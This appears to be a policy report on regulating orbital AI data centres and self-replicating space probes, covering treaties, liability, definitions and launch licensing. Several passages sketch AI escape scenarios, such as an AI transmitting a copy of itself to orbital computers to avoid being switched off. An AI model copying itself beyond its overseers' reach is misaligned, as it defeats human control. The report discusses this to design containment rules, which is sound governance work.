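| 2033 | 1 |
| 2035 | 100,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 |

About 17,000 satellites operate in orbit today. SpaceX expects to start deploying its AI satellites as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*. However, SpaceX has warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Via Satellite (2026).

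The hardware already in space is modest. In 2025 Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. By May 2026, according to Forethought, China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites and had run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a paper from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, describes the Chinese project as part of a broader military and intelligence strategy. A military role would make an international ban harder to negotiate.

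Forethought expects orbital data centres to remain a negligible share of the world's AI computing until at least 2030. If launch costs fall far enough, it thinks they could make up much of the new capacity built during the 2030s. A rule restricting orbital computing would therefore disrupt little if governments adopted it now, but adopting it a decade later might mean dismantling a large industry.

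SpaceX would probably dominate that industry at first. It has the only rocket likely to be cheap enough in the near future, and it owns the AI developer xAI. Brookings' *Orbital data centers feasibility gap is a governance risk* warns that competing AI companies may have to rely on SpaceX, and notes that Anthropic and Google have already shown interest in working with it. This dependence would concentrate power in one company, but it could also make a rule easier to apply, since a government could regulate most of the industry through one licence holder.

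### Whether agreements to halt AI would reach orbit

Researchers have drafted international agreements to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. One detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers such AI an extinction risk. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit how much computing anyone uses to train an AI.

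Their plan would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.

The paper's main text does not discuss computers in orbit. It argues that enforcement should be global because anyone building superintelligence "anywhere on earth" would threaten everyone, but the phrase seems to mean "everywhere" and probably has no bearing on satellites.

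If the 16-chip limit did apply in orbit, it would effectively ban larger clusters there until remote monitoring could replace inspections, because inspectors cannot visit a satellite regularly. Scher and colleagues say that remote methods are at an early stage and that cheaters could probably get around them if the chips' locations were unknown. Unknown locations are less of a problem in orbit, because other countries can track satellites.

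A limit on chips would also have to specify whether it applied to each satellite or to the whole network. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about five years to carry out 10^24 operations. A network of 160 satellites with one H100 each could do it in six months, although each satellite would be far below the limit. Such a network could not yet train a large model efficiently because the links between satellites are much too slow, but Google is designing tightly packed formations that would allow faster links.

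Better software would make any fixed limit less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year, which compounds to a factor of 243 over a satellite's typical five-year life. Even after losing 38% of its capacity to chip failures, a constellation could then train a model that would have required about 150 times its original hardware at launch. Inspectors could respond by removing chips from a data center on Earth, but the owner of a constellation would have to switch satellites off or bring them down.

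Other proposals restrict what an AI does, wherever it runs. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing that set out several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This would rule out an AI that could transfer itself to a satellite on its own, but it would not stop a company from putting the same AI there.

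### Objections to an Earth-bound rule

Space is less of a legal vacuum than some people claim, because satellites depend on Earth. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) explains that traffic from SpaceX's data centres would pass through its Starlink network to authorised stations on the ground. A government could order the stations it licenses to stop carrying that traffic. It could also fine the company, prosecute its managers, or stop it from launching replacements. An AI cut off from the ground would keep running on solar power, but it could do little harm unless it could control other machines in space.

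Satellites are also fragile and easy to find. Forethought concludes that orbital data centres would be harder to steal from than those on Earth but easier to destroy, and nobody would be inside them during an attack. Their vulnerability is reassuring if there are a few large stations, but much less so if there are a million satellites. An anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, while a replacement satellite costs a few million. Even at $10 million a shot, destroying 1% of a million satellites would cost $100 billion, and the debris would endanger every other country's satellites.

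Another objection is that an AI does not have to be in space to act there. An AI in a data centre in Texas could operate robots on the Moon by radio, with a round-trip delay of less than three seconds. For robots on Mars, it could send a day's instructions at a time and leave simpler software to carry them out. Even a total ban on advanced AI in space would therefore not stop a dangerous AI from controlling a factory there.

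The rule would still make that AI easier to stop, because people could reach the computers it ran on. But this advantage would disappear if the machines in space had enough computing power to run the AI, since the AI could transmit a copy of itself to them. To be useful, the rule would have to limit the computers in space as well as the AI that their owners intended to run on them.

The rule would also have drawbacks. Richards and colleagues describe uses for AI in landing spacecraft, maintaining life support and deflecting asteroids, where waiting for instructions from Earth could be fatal. A high threshold could exempt the simple, specialised software that does such work today. It would be harder to justify refusing a more capable system to a crew on Mars whose air supply was failing when the nearest human engineer was up to 22 light-minutes away.

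The most serious objection is that the worst dangers may arise on Earth first. Developers train the most capable AI models in huge clusters of closely connected chips, which Forethought thinks orbital data centres will struggle to match. The first superintelligence, if anyone builds one, will therefore probably run on Earth. The harms that Scher and colleagues fear, such as cyberattacks, new biological weapons and an AI takeover, would not require computers in space. A rule keeping AI on Earth could make such an AI easier to contain, but only if people were also willing and able to switch it off.

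## What a treaty ban would prohibit

No treaty forbids launching a self-replicating probe, but existing space law would still create obstacles. A new treaty is worth negotiating only if those obstacles are too weak. They are fairly strong before launch and much weaker once the probe starts copying itself.

### What existing treaties already restrict

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty gives governments a duty of continuing supervision. It arguably bars a government from approving a probe that nobody can control, because the government could hardly supervise the probe's copies. But each government judges for itself whether it is meeting this duty, and one that wanted the launch to go ahead could decide that a built-in limit on the number of generations was enough supervision.

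Article IX would require the government to hold consultations if it had reason to believe the probe could harmfully interfere with other countries' activities. Digging up an asteroid that another country was studying would probably count as harmful interference. The article's rule against harmful contamination fits less well, because the first probe brings foreign matter to the asteroid but its copies are made mostly of the asteroid's own material.

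The treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in space would not help much either. The treaty does not define these weapons, but a UN commission's 1948 definition includes future weapons as destructive as atomic bombs. That definition might cover a probe designed to attack planets, but not one designed to explore or mine.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 comes closer to a restriction. It applies to every celestial body in the Solar System except Earth. Article 7 requires parties to avoid disrupting the existing balance of these environments, through contamination or other means. Article 6 lets them use appropriate quantities of local minerals to support scientific missions. A probe that built two or three copies for research might comply with both articles, while one whose copies kept replicating would not. However, the agreement has fewer than 20 parties, and the biggest space powers have not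 joined, as the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours notes in *Space governance*.

### Liability for a copy that nobody launched

Suppose a company in Luxembourg pays to launch a self-replicating probe from New Zealand. The probe lands on an asteroid and builds a copy, the copy builds another, and this third machine destroys a Japanese spacecraft. New Zealand is a launching state because it provided the launch site, and Luxembourg arguably is one too because its company bought the launch.

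If the original probe had hit the spacecraft, Japan would have an ordinary claim under the 1972 Liability Convention, which elaborates on Article VII. Japan would have to prove fault because the collision happened in space. A launching state is liable regardless of fault only for damage on Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. The law firm Ashurst points out that the convention does not define fault, and that its claims commission's decisions are binding only if the parties agree.

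Japan's claim would also be harder to make because nobody launched the machine that did the damage. However, Article VII covers damage by a launched object "or its component parts", according to the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages*. If the third machine ran on computer chips that the original probe had carried from Earth, Japan could argue that a component of a launched object caused the collision. Perversely, liability would then be weakest for the most self-sufficient machines, since a copy with 95% closure contains parts from Earth and one with full closure contains none.

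Japan could argue instead that the original launch caused the damage, and that Luxembourg was at fault for allowing a machine that nobody could stop. This argument is plausible for an early copy that was following its builders' instructions, but much less so for the fiftieth generation, whose behaviour may result more from copying errors than from anything the builders did.

Article VI may offer Japan a better argument, because it makes states responsible for their national activities and not only for the objects they launch. Running a replicator is an activity of the Luxembourg company wherever the hardware came from. If the company lost control of the replicator, Luxembourg's failure to supervise the company could itself be a breach. Luxembourg might reply that another state was responsible, but according to *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, several states may be responsible for the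 same private activity.

No court or claims commission appears to have ruled on such a case, and states have rarely used the liability rules. In the best-known claim, Canada asked the Soviet Union for about C$6 million after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, and settled for C$3 million.

The Liability Convention covers only death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, so nobody would have a claim if a probe's descendants consumed an unowned asteroid. Owners might try to disown machines they could no longer control. *Spacecraft Satellites Space Objects*, an entry in the same encyclopedia, notes that neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Moon Agreement prohibits abandoning a space object.

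In *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, Cooper (2014) expects a wave of probes to spread across the galaxy, with good and bad consequences. He asks people to consider the probes when thinking about interstellar travel and "to take responsibility for their actions". His abstract does not ask for a ban. A treaty could partly do what he asks by making the launching states liable for every descendant of their probes. But liability can't replace prevention if the worst case is runaway replication that nobody can stop, because no one might be left to pay or receive compensation.

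### Four forms of ban

A total prohibition would forbid anyone to launch a replicator or build one off-world, for any purpose. It is the easiest form of ban to explain, and any sign of replication would be evidence of a breach. It would also have the largest downside, because it would rule out lunar factories that build most of their own expansion.

A ban on interstellar launches would still allow those factories, and it could be based on a physical test. A craft at Earth's distance from the Sun escapes the Solar System if it moves faster than about 42 kilometres per second relative to the Sun. But launch speed alone is not enough to apply the test, because a slower craft can gain speed later by passing close to Jupiter, as both Voyager probes did.

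The test would also catch craft that cannot replicate. The International Space Science Institute in Bern counts seven objects already leaving the Solar System. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to use a laser to send hundreds or thousands of tiny probes towards another star. None of these can copy itself. But a replicating factory on an asteroid would be legal, and it could later build interstellar probes. The ban would therefore have to cover departures from anywhere in the Solar System, not just launches from Earth.

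Most of the published suggestions would allow launches with multilateral permission. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that countries agree not to launch probes to settle other star systems, either for a limited time or unless a launch has broad international support. It also suggests that treaties permit missions beyond the Solar System only with strong international consensus. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a rule might meet little opposition in a new space treaty because few people pay attention to the issue.

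MacAskill and Moorhouse want to delay interstellar settlement so that people can first use advanced AI to work out how to govern it. They expect AI to speed up technology so much that settlement becomes possible soon after industry takes hold in space. Star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first might keep them forever. Because this worries them more than runaway replication, their rule would apply even to probes that worked exactly as intended.

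MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) adds the option of allowing travel beyond the Solar System only if someone has verified that its purpose is scientific. Voyager would qualify, but so would a self-replicating probe that only did research, even though it could carry all the risks of runaway copying.

None of these suggestions includes a voting rule. If all 118 parties to the Outer Space Treaty had to agree, any one of them could block a launch. If a two-thirds majority of 79 votes were enough, a launch could be approved even if the United States, China and Russia all voted against it. Countries with large space programmes would probably insist on a veto, which would also let them protect one another's refusals.

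Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes allowing probes to leave the Solar System only if each carries a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", powerful enough to control whatever colony the probe establishes. The nightwatchman would stop the colony from sending out further probes unless they carried a copy of it, and would prevent anyone there from creating catastrophic weapons or vast amounts of suffering. Launches might have to wait until people had agreed on the nightwatchman's rules.

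This addresses the problem of distance, since the enforcer travels with the probe. But the safeguard would also replicate, and a flaw shared by every copy would affect every colony. Forethought acknowledges this weakness and suggests using several different designs, though each extra design adds another chance that one is faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only its narrow set of rules. The proposal also requires putting a superintelligence in space, which a rule keeping all advanced AI on Earth would forbid.

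A moratorium would suspend launches for a period that begins or ends with a specified event. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe similar "if... then" agreements, which might take effect once an AI-driven surge in technology had begun, or once the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. They propose these agreements to restrict the taking of resources, not the launch of replicators. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill is also addressing ownership when he calls for making "seizers keepers" claims clearly illegal.

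A replicator treaty could also use a trigger. Governments might accept a restriction more readily if it didn't apply until the danger was close, but the trigger has to come early enough. A space economy that doubled every year would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's to the same size in less than seven years, and by then replicators might already be operating. A better trigger would be the first test on Earth in which a machine copies itself from raw materials.

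MacAskill recommends that major new laws expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless governments renew them. He cites Intelsat, the international satellite network, whose founders began with interim agreements and replaced them about nine years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. If a moratorium on replicators worked this way, one powerful state could end it by refusing to renew it. A moratorium that continued until the parties voted to lift it would be safer, but fewer states might sign.

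### Choosing a definition

All four forms need a rule for telling a replicator from other machines or spacecraft. The rule could depend on what a machine can do, what its owner intends, how much of itself it can make, or how many generations of copies it can produce.

The table applies these tests to four cases. The capability test is whether the machine can make a working copy of itself from materials it finds. The 90% figure in the closure test is only an example. The generation test forbids copies that can make further copies.

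| Case | Capability | Intent to replicate | Closure above 90% | More than one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printer on a space station | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lunar factory that imports its chips | Unclear | Depends on the owner's plans | Forbidden | Forbidden if its copies can copy |
| Humanoid robots assembling more robots from shipped kits | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
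| Microbes sent to another world | Forbidden | Forbidden if deliberate | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The printer passes every test because it depends on plastic from Earth and can't make its own motors or electronics. But a station might also have a lathe, a furnace and a robot arm, and together the machines might be able to make nearly everything on board. The ban therefore has to cover sets of machines, because a rule applied to each machine separately would miss this. Even Freitas's 1980 probe does not copy itself directly, but carries a factory that builds the copy.

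If a capability test covers only machines that need no imports from Earth, it would allow a lunar factory that imports one gram of chips per copy, along with almost any other replicator that people could build soon. Ignoring small imports would close this gap, but the test would then need a limit on how much a machine can import, which would make it a closure test.

Closure, as a percentage by mass, is a poor measure of how hard the missing parts are to make. *What the Comments Taught Me* (Marinko, 2026) argues that manufacturing processes limit self-replicating probes more than physics does. On this view, the last 1% of a machine could take more equipment to make than the other 99%. A treaty could instead list critical processes, such as making chips, but the list would need updating whenever engineers found another way to make the same part.

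The tests give opposite results for humanoid robots. Robots that assemble more robots from shipped kits produce generation after generation, but their owner can stop them by sending no more kits. A simple generation test would ban this harmless work. If the robots also mined ore and made the parts, they and their workshop would together form a replicating system, even though no single robot could copy itself.

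A generation limit also does not cap the number of machines unless it includes a limit on copies per machine. If each machine makes *b* copies and copying stops after *g* generations, the total, including the original, is 1 + *b* + *b*² + ... + *b*^*g*. The total is 2,047 machines with two copies each and ten generations, and 1,001,001 with a thousand copies each and two generations.

Microbes are the purest replicators in the table, since they need only suitable chemicals and energy. A literal capability test would forbid sending astronauts to Mars, because each of them carries trillions of bacteria. Planetary protection guidelines from COSPAR, an international scientific committee, already deal with microbes on spacecraft, so a replicator treaty could exempt them. The treaty would also have to exempt people, because a settlement with enough machine tools can reproduce itself, and banning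 such settlements would prevent people from settling space.

A ban based on intent would avoid many of these technical disputes. 80,000 Hours suggests that arms control may be easier if it focuses on intent rather than specific capabilities, or if it begins before anyone has built the weapon. But an owner could launch a factory intending only to make solar panels, then later decide to copy the factory.

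### Earlier attempts to restrict replicators

People who worried about nanotechnology faced the same definition problem around 2000. They feared that microscopic machines might copy themselves by consuming living things, a scenario known as "grey goo". The Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, published voluntary guidelines for developers. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also recommended making replicators depend on an artificial fuel or ingredient, and encrypting their instructions so that any copying error would scramble the entire set.

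These safeguards would only partly work in space. Imported chips could serve as the artificial ingredient, and encryption would address the fear that descendants would inherit small errors. But an asteroid is a natural, uncontrolled environment, so every self-replicating probe would break the central rule. The guidelines rest on the assumption that replicators could do their useful work inside a factory or laboratory, whereas a probe replicates because it is far from one.

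*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) called for "an immediate international moratorium, if not outright ban" on artificial life experiments in non-biological hardware. Freitas, who had designed a self-replicating probe twenty years earlier, estimated that nanorobots would need about 20 months to consume Earth's living matter if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he considered close to the threshold for immediate detection.

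In his proposal, Freitas defined artificial life as "autonomous foraging replicators". He excluded purely biological replicators because existing guidelines covered them, and software simulations because he considered them essential preparation. The definition has no limit on size or place, so read literally, it would cover any self-replicating probe, including his own design.

Soon after the proposal, a mailing-list post from May 2000, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, warned that calling for a moratorium so early could lead to a ban on all nanotechnology. Freitas made a related argument with Merkle in 2004, writing that attempts to block research on molecular nanotechnology would fail and would mainly delay responsible groups developing defences. They still expected governments to regulate artificial replicators very tightly. The two positions are compatible if the restriction applies to particular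 machines and not to research. A ban on launches would meet this condition easily, since engineers could continue to design and test replicators on Earth.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 instead defines its ban by purpose. Parties may not develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory can keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not tonnes of it. Because the ban has no fixed list of agents, it also covers those that did not exist in 1972.

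The drawback of this flexibility is that parties have to judge one another's purposes. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the convention, which has no inspectorate. MacAskill and Moorhouse give biological weapons as their example of an agreement that nearly every major country would want but that is very hard to verify and enforce.

A purpose test suits germ weapons better than self-replicating probes. The Biological Weapons Convention targets people who mean harm, while much of the case against such probes concerns well-meaning builders who lose control. Explorers and mining companies have peaceful purposes, so they would pass the test. The convention's rule about types and quantities is more useful because it requires a reason for the amount as well as the aim. Under a similar rule for space, a research mission would have to justify the ability to make a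 million copies when ten would do.

### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration. No government or organisation has proposed it.

> No party shall launch a replicating system, build one beyond Earth, or allow its nationals to do either, unless two-thirds of the parties have approved. A replicating system is a set of machines that could, without people on site, make a working copy of the whole set from materials found beyond Earth. It may still qualify if it needs electronic chips from Earth. Sending equipment or instructions that give existing machines this ability counts as building a replicating system. For liability, each launching state shall treat every copy, in any generation, as an object that it launched. Living organisms, and software that copies itself only between existing computers, are not replicating systems.

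In paragraph 2, "shall" would be better than "may", which is too loose for a treaty. With that correction, the clause would prohibit Freitas's probe and the lunar factory that imports its chips. It would also prohibit humanoid robots if they and their workshop can make more robots from local ore, but not if they assemble kits from Earth. The station's printer and an ordinary orbital data centre would remain legal. Good intentions would not exempt a careless builder. Japan would no longer have to argue about where the third machine came from, provided that the launching states have joined the treaty.

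A company could evade the clause by redesigning its factory to need one imported part other than a chip. If each copy needed a 10-gram bearing, the bearings for a million copies would weigh only 10 tonnes, and the company could send them all with the first factory. Exempting small imports of every kind would close this gap, but the treaty would then have to define "small" numerically.

The phrase "without people on site" creates another gap, because a company could avoid the rule by stationing one technician at an otherwise automatic factory. But if the phrase were removed, a growing lunar town might need approval from 79 countries to build its next workshop.

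The word "could" is the hardest to define. If it covers machines that lack only the right instructions, the clause may apply to almost every versatile factory in space. If it does not, a company can legally launch such a factory and transmit the instructions later. Paragraph 3 makes that transmission a breach, but other countries might not learn of it until the factory had built a copy of itself.

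## Launch licensing as a control point

A treaty binds governments, so each government would have to apply a ban to its own companies. The best time to do that is before launch, while the machine is still in a building that officials can enter. Only about a dozen countries can put a payload into orbit on their own rockets, and they use a few dozen sites between them. Rockets take years to develop, and missile-warning satellites can detect the heat of a launch almost at once, so a launch program is much harder to hide than a laboratory. Governments also have a legal reason to check payloads, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes them responsible for what their companies do in space.

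Most countries that launch rockets therefore already require a licence. None of their laws appears to mention self-replicating machines.

### How the United States approves a launch

The operator of a private rocket carrying a seed factory to the Moon needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if the rocket launches from American soil or the operator is an American company. According to the FAA (2026), all these licences have come under a single rule, Part 450, since March 2026, which replaced four older rules.

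Much of the work on a licence concerns the rocket. The operator has to show that expected public casualties are no more than 1 in 10,000 per launch. It also has to show that it can pay for an accident, usually through insurance, with a ceiling of $500 million for claims by outsiders. These requirements cover the flight, not what the payload does after delivery.

The FAA considers the cargo in a payload review. The factory's owner can request one before the rocket operator applies for its licence, according to the FAA's *Payload Reviews*. The rule itself is in the eCFR's *Payload review and determination* (the eCFR is the government's online code of regulations). The FAA approves a payload if the owner has every other licence it needs and if the launch would not jeopardise any of the following:

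- public health and safety, or the safety of property;
- national security or foreign policy interests;
- the international obligations of the United States.

The FAA consults the Department of Defense on security and the Department of State on foreign policy and treaties. It can also consult other agencies, such as NASA. If an issue could block approval, the FAA must tell the applicant in writing, and the applicant can respond or change the plan. If the FAA refuses approval, it must give its reasons, and the applicant can challenge the refusal.

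The factory will also need a radio licence from the FCC. Its owner must describe its frequencies and orbits and explain how it will avoid creating debris. The FCC asks whether a licence would serve the public interest, which could cover almost any concern, but it interprets its powers more narrowly. When it approved SpaceX's million data-centre satellites, it dismissed objections about environmental harm and other subjects outside its authority, according to KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026).

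### Whether anyone would ask about replication or AI

No US agency has to ask whether a payload can copy itself or what AI it carries. The FAA comes closest, because applicants must state the payload's function, composition and "intended operations during the lifetime of the payload". If the payload were a factory, an owner who planned to copy it would have to disclose that or give a false answer. But an owner who planned only to make solar panels could answer truthfully without mentioning that the same machines could build another factory.

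AI would be even easier to miss. Applicants must disclose any encryption of the payload's stored data and radio links, but the list of required information does not mention software or computing power. Its last item lets the FAA demand any other information it needs for its decision, so an official who thought to ask about either could do so.

The FAA could probably refuse to license the launch of a replicator by citing international obligations. The State Department might advise that the launch would breach the duty of supervision in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. The Defense Department might object to one company controlling a rapidly growing industrial base. Public safety would be a weaker reason to refuse a factory bound for the Moon, because no one lives there. Any refusal on these grounds would depend on officials' judgement.

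The FCC would be less likely to intervene. Its debris rules might matter if a replicator operated in Earth orbit, but the agency wrote them for satellites that people launch. Mondaq notes that when the FCC revised its licensing rules in 2026, it considered it "premature to adopt" special debris standards for large constellations before working out the necessary parameters. The FCC could argue with much more justification that standards for replicators are premature. The Department of Commerce also licenses satellites that photograph or otherwise sense the Earth, but that licence has no bearing on a lunar factory.

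The American Astronomical Society faced a milder version of this problem when it opposed SpaceX's satellites. It argued that no other licensing agency could address its concerns about optical and infrared astronomy, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). The FCC decided that SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation was enough. Someone worried about the satellites' AI would have had even less precedent to cite, because the FCC has at least handled astronomers' complaints before.

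Such gaps may grow. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that both agencies are limiting their reviews to the interests Congress expressly assigned them. In July 2026, for example, the FAA proposed to waive specified requirements of 13 environmental and natural resource laws for certain space licences. An agency that interprets its powers this narrowly is unlikely to address self-replication unless Congress tells it to.

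### Authorisation for new kinds of space activity

American officials have known about the wider gap for years. Congress gave the FAA authority over launch and re-entry, the FCC authority over radio, and the Department of Commerce authority over remote sensing, but it has never decided who should regulate newer activities, such as making things in orbit. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) describes the failed attempts to settle this. The Obama administration wanted to give the job to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. A bill to give it to Commerce almost passed in 2018. In 2023 the Biden administration sent Congress its own plan just as a House committee was about to consider a very different bill, and both stalled.

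The Trump administration is now proceeding without Congress. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) acknowledges that in-space manufacturing, orbital computing and lunar operations fall outside existing legal authority. It proposes a voluntary certificate for such missions. A company would file one application, and the interested agencies would review it together.

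The proposal would make refusal difficult. The Secretary of Commerce would have to approve an application unless it met one of four grounds for denial:

1. The applicant is unlikely or unable to keep its commitments.
2. The mission is likely to harm national security.
3. It is likely to breach international obligations or damage foreign relations.
4. It is likely to create unacceptable dangers to public safety or to operations in space.

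The last three would apply only if conditions on the certificate could not solve the problem. An agency that objected would also have to show that the risk was "specific and compelling" rather than a generalised concern, that its remedy would work, and that nothing less restrictive would do. Objections to replicators would have difficulty meeting this test because nobody has a working replicator whose risks could be measured. The agencies would have 30 days for their review, with up to two 30-day extensions. The Secretary would normally have to decide within 120 days, though a dispute could extend that to 180.

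Parts of the proposal would suit a replicator rule quite well. Applicants would describe their spacecraft's physical form and planned operations. They would also attest that it was not a weapon and carried no weapons of mass destruction, and the government could easily add a similar statement about self-replication. After approval, they would have to report material changes to the mission. A company that had chosen to apply for the certificate would therefore have to tell the government if it later decided to turn its solar-panel factory into a replicator.

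The certificate is still experimental. On 12 November 2026 the Office of Space Commerce chose four companies for a pilot, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Commerce Office Picks 4 Firms for Certification Pilot* (2026). They are Cowboy Space, Portal Space Systems, Redwire's subsidiary SpaceMD, and Starcloud, the startup that put an H100 chip in orbit. The office had received close to 40 submissions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Office of Space Commerce Picks 4 for Certification Pilot*.

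The pilot's certificates will not be binding. The National Law Review's *Office of Space Commerce Launches Mission Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) explains that the companies must still obtain all their usual licences, and that the FAA and FCC can decide how much weight to give a certificate. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Space Commerce Certificate Industry Comment* points out that no statute directly authorises such a system and says Congress will eventually have to pass one.

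The first application form was out for public comment at the start of December 2026, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification*, so anyone who wants the US government to ask about replication or AI could suggest questions now. But the proposal would also let the FAA rely on a certificate instead of conducting its own review of security and treaty issues. A process that presumes approval might then replace the FAA's open-ended power to ask questions.

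### China, New Zealand and the European Union

The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence now regulates China's civil launches under interim measures from 2002. Applicants must normally file nine months before the planned launch and show that the project will not endanger national security or conflict with China's foreign policy or treaties. These criteria resemble the FAA's and are broad enough for officials to refuse to license a replicator. The measures also apply when a Chinese company launches its own satellite from another country, but they do not cover military launches.

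New Zealand, where the American company Rocket Lab launches many of its rockets, has a system that would be easier to adapt. Its 2017 space law requires a separate permit for each payload or series of payloads. In 2019 the government published a list of payloads it would not allow, including any that contribute to nuclear weapons programmes, are meant to interfere with other spacecraft, or are likely to cause serious or irreversible harm to the environment. A runaway replicator might fit the last category, particularly if officials decided that "environment" included the Moon. The government could also add replicators to the list, so companies would know they were banned before spending money on a design.

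The proposed EU Space Act, published by the European Commission in June 2025, would use access to the EU market as leverage. It sets rules on debris, cybersecurity and environmental impact. National authorities would license European operators, and foreign operators would have to meet comparable standards to sell space services in the EU. This could work well for orbital data centres that need European customers, but it would have little effect on a mining company that sold nothing in Europe or a probe that would not return to Earth. The proposal excludes spacecraft used only for defence or national security, and it has no category for self-replicating machines.

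### Three payloads that tested the system

Swarm Technologies, a California startup, wanted to launch four communications satellites, each about the size of a thick slice of bread. The FCC refused permission in December 2017 because it feared such small objects would be hard to track. In January 2018 an Indian rocket launched them anyway. Spaceflight, which had arranged the launch, said its customers were responsible for getting their own licences.

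The FAA had no say because the rocket was neither American nor launched from the United States. The FCC acted after the launch, and in a December 2018 settlement Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and to notify the FCC before future launches. A month later, Swarm announced that it had raised $25 million from investors. The penalty may have deterred other startups from launching without a licence, but it did nothing about the satellites already in orbit. Similarly, a fine of any size would not stop a replicator that had started copying itself.

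Beresheet, a private Israeli lander, took off from Florida in February 2019 and crashed on the Moon that April. It carried an archive from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American nonprofit that sends libraries into space. Months later the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, revealed that the archive also contained thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, microscopic animals known for surviving harsh conditions. He said he had not told the lander's owner, SpaceIL, about them.

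The FAA now requires applicants to list hosted payloads, which are items that a spacecraft carries for someone else. The rule came after the Beresheet launch, but it would not have revealed the tardigrades on board, because SpaceIL did not know about them. Tardigrades can reproduce, though not on the Moon, where they have no liquid water. Nobody could hide a 100-tonne factory this way, but a supplier could, without the owner's knowledge, load a part's memory with instructions that would turn an ordinary factory into a replicator.

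In the dispute over human remains, US officials knew about the payload before launch. Peregrine, a lander built by the American company Astrobotic, was due to take cremated remains to the Moon for two memorial companies. In December 2023 Buu Nygren, president of the Navajo Nation, wrote to NASA and the Department of Transportation asking them to delay the launch because the Moon is sacred to the Navajo and many other Indigenous peoples. The White House held a meeting about his objection, but the rocket took off on schedule on 8 January 2024. NASA had paid to put its own instruments on the lander, and its officials said the agency had no control over the other cargo.

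The Navajo Nation objected on religious grounds to the cremated remains aboard the Peregrine lander. Peregrine leaked propellant and never reached the Moon, but the dispute showed a limit of the FAA's payload review. A religious objection does not fit easily under safety, security or treaty obligations, and calling this one foreign policy would have stretched the term, because the Navajo Nation is inside the United States. Officials would have stronger grounds to refuse a self-replicating spacecraft, but they would still be relying on rules written for other purposes.

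### What a replicator licence might require

A specific licence would remove some of that uncertainty. No government has proposed one, so the following is only a sketch. Every applicant for a payload review could state whether the payload can make a large share of its own parts and whether it carries computers able to run advanced AI. Most satellite owners would answer no to both and face no further questions on either point. This would help keep the work manageable, which matters because a new US policy aims for launch sites that can support more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026).

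An owner who answered yes to the first question would have to declare the machine's closure and its stock of imported parts. The two numbers together limit how many copies it can make. If a factory of mass *M* has closure *c* and carries a stock of imported parts with mass *S*, the number of copies it can build without further deliveries is at most:

*S* / ((1 − *c*) × *M*)

For example, a 20-tonne stock would be enough for four copies of a 100-tonne factory with 95% closure, but for 20 copies if the true closure were 99%. Small errors in the closure estimate matter most when closure is high, so officials would need a list of the parts the factory cannot make, with evidence for each, rather than just a percentage.

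The owner would also have to declare whether the machine can start a copy, change its own instructions or choose a new site without human approval. Officials would also need to know what AI controls it, how much computing power it has, and who can send it new software. A factory that needs a person to approve each copy is much less worrying than one that can copy itself without approval, provided its software can't remove that requirement.

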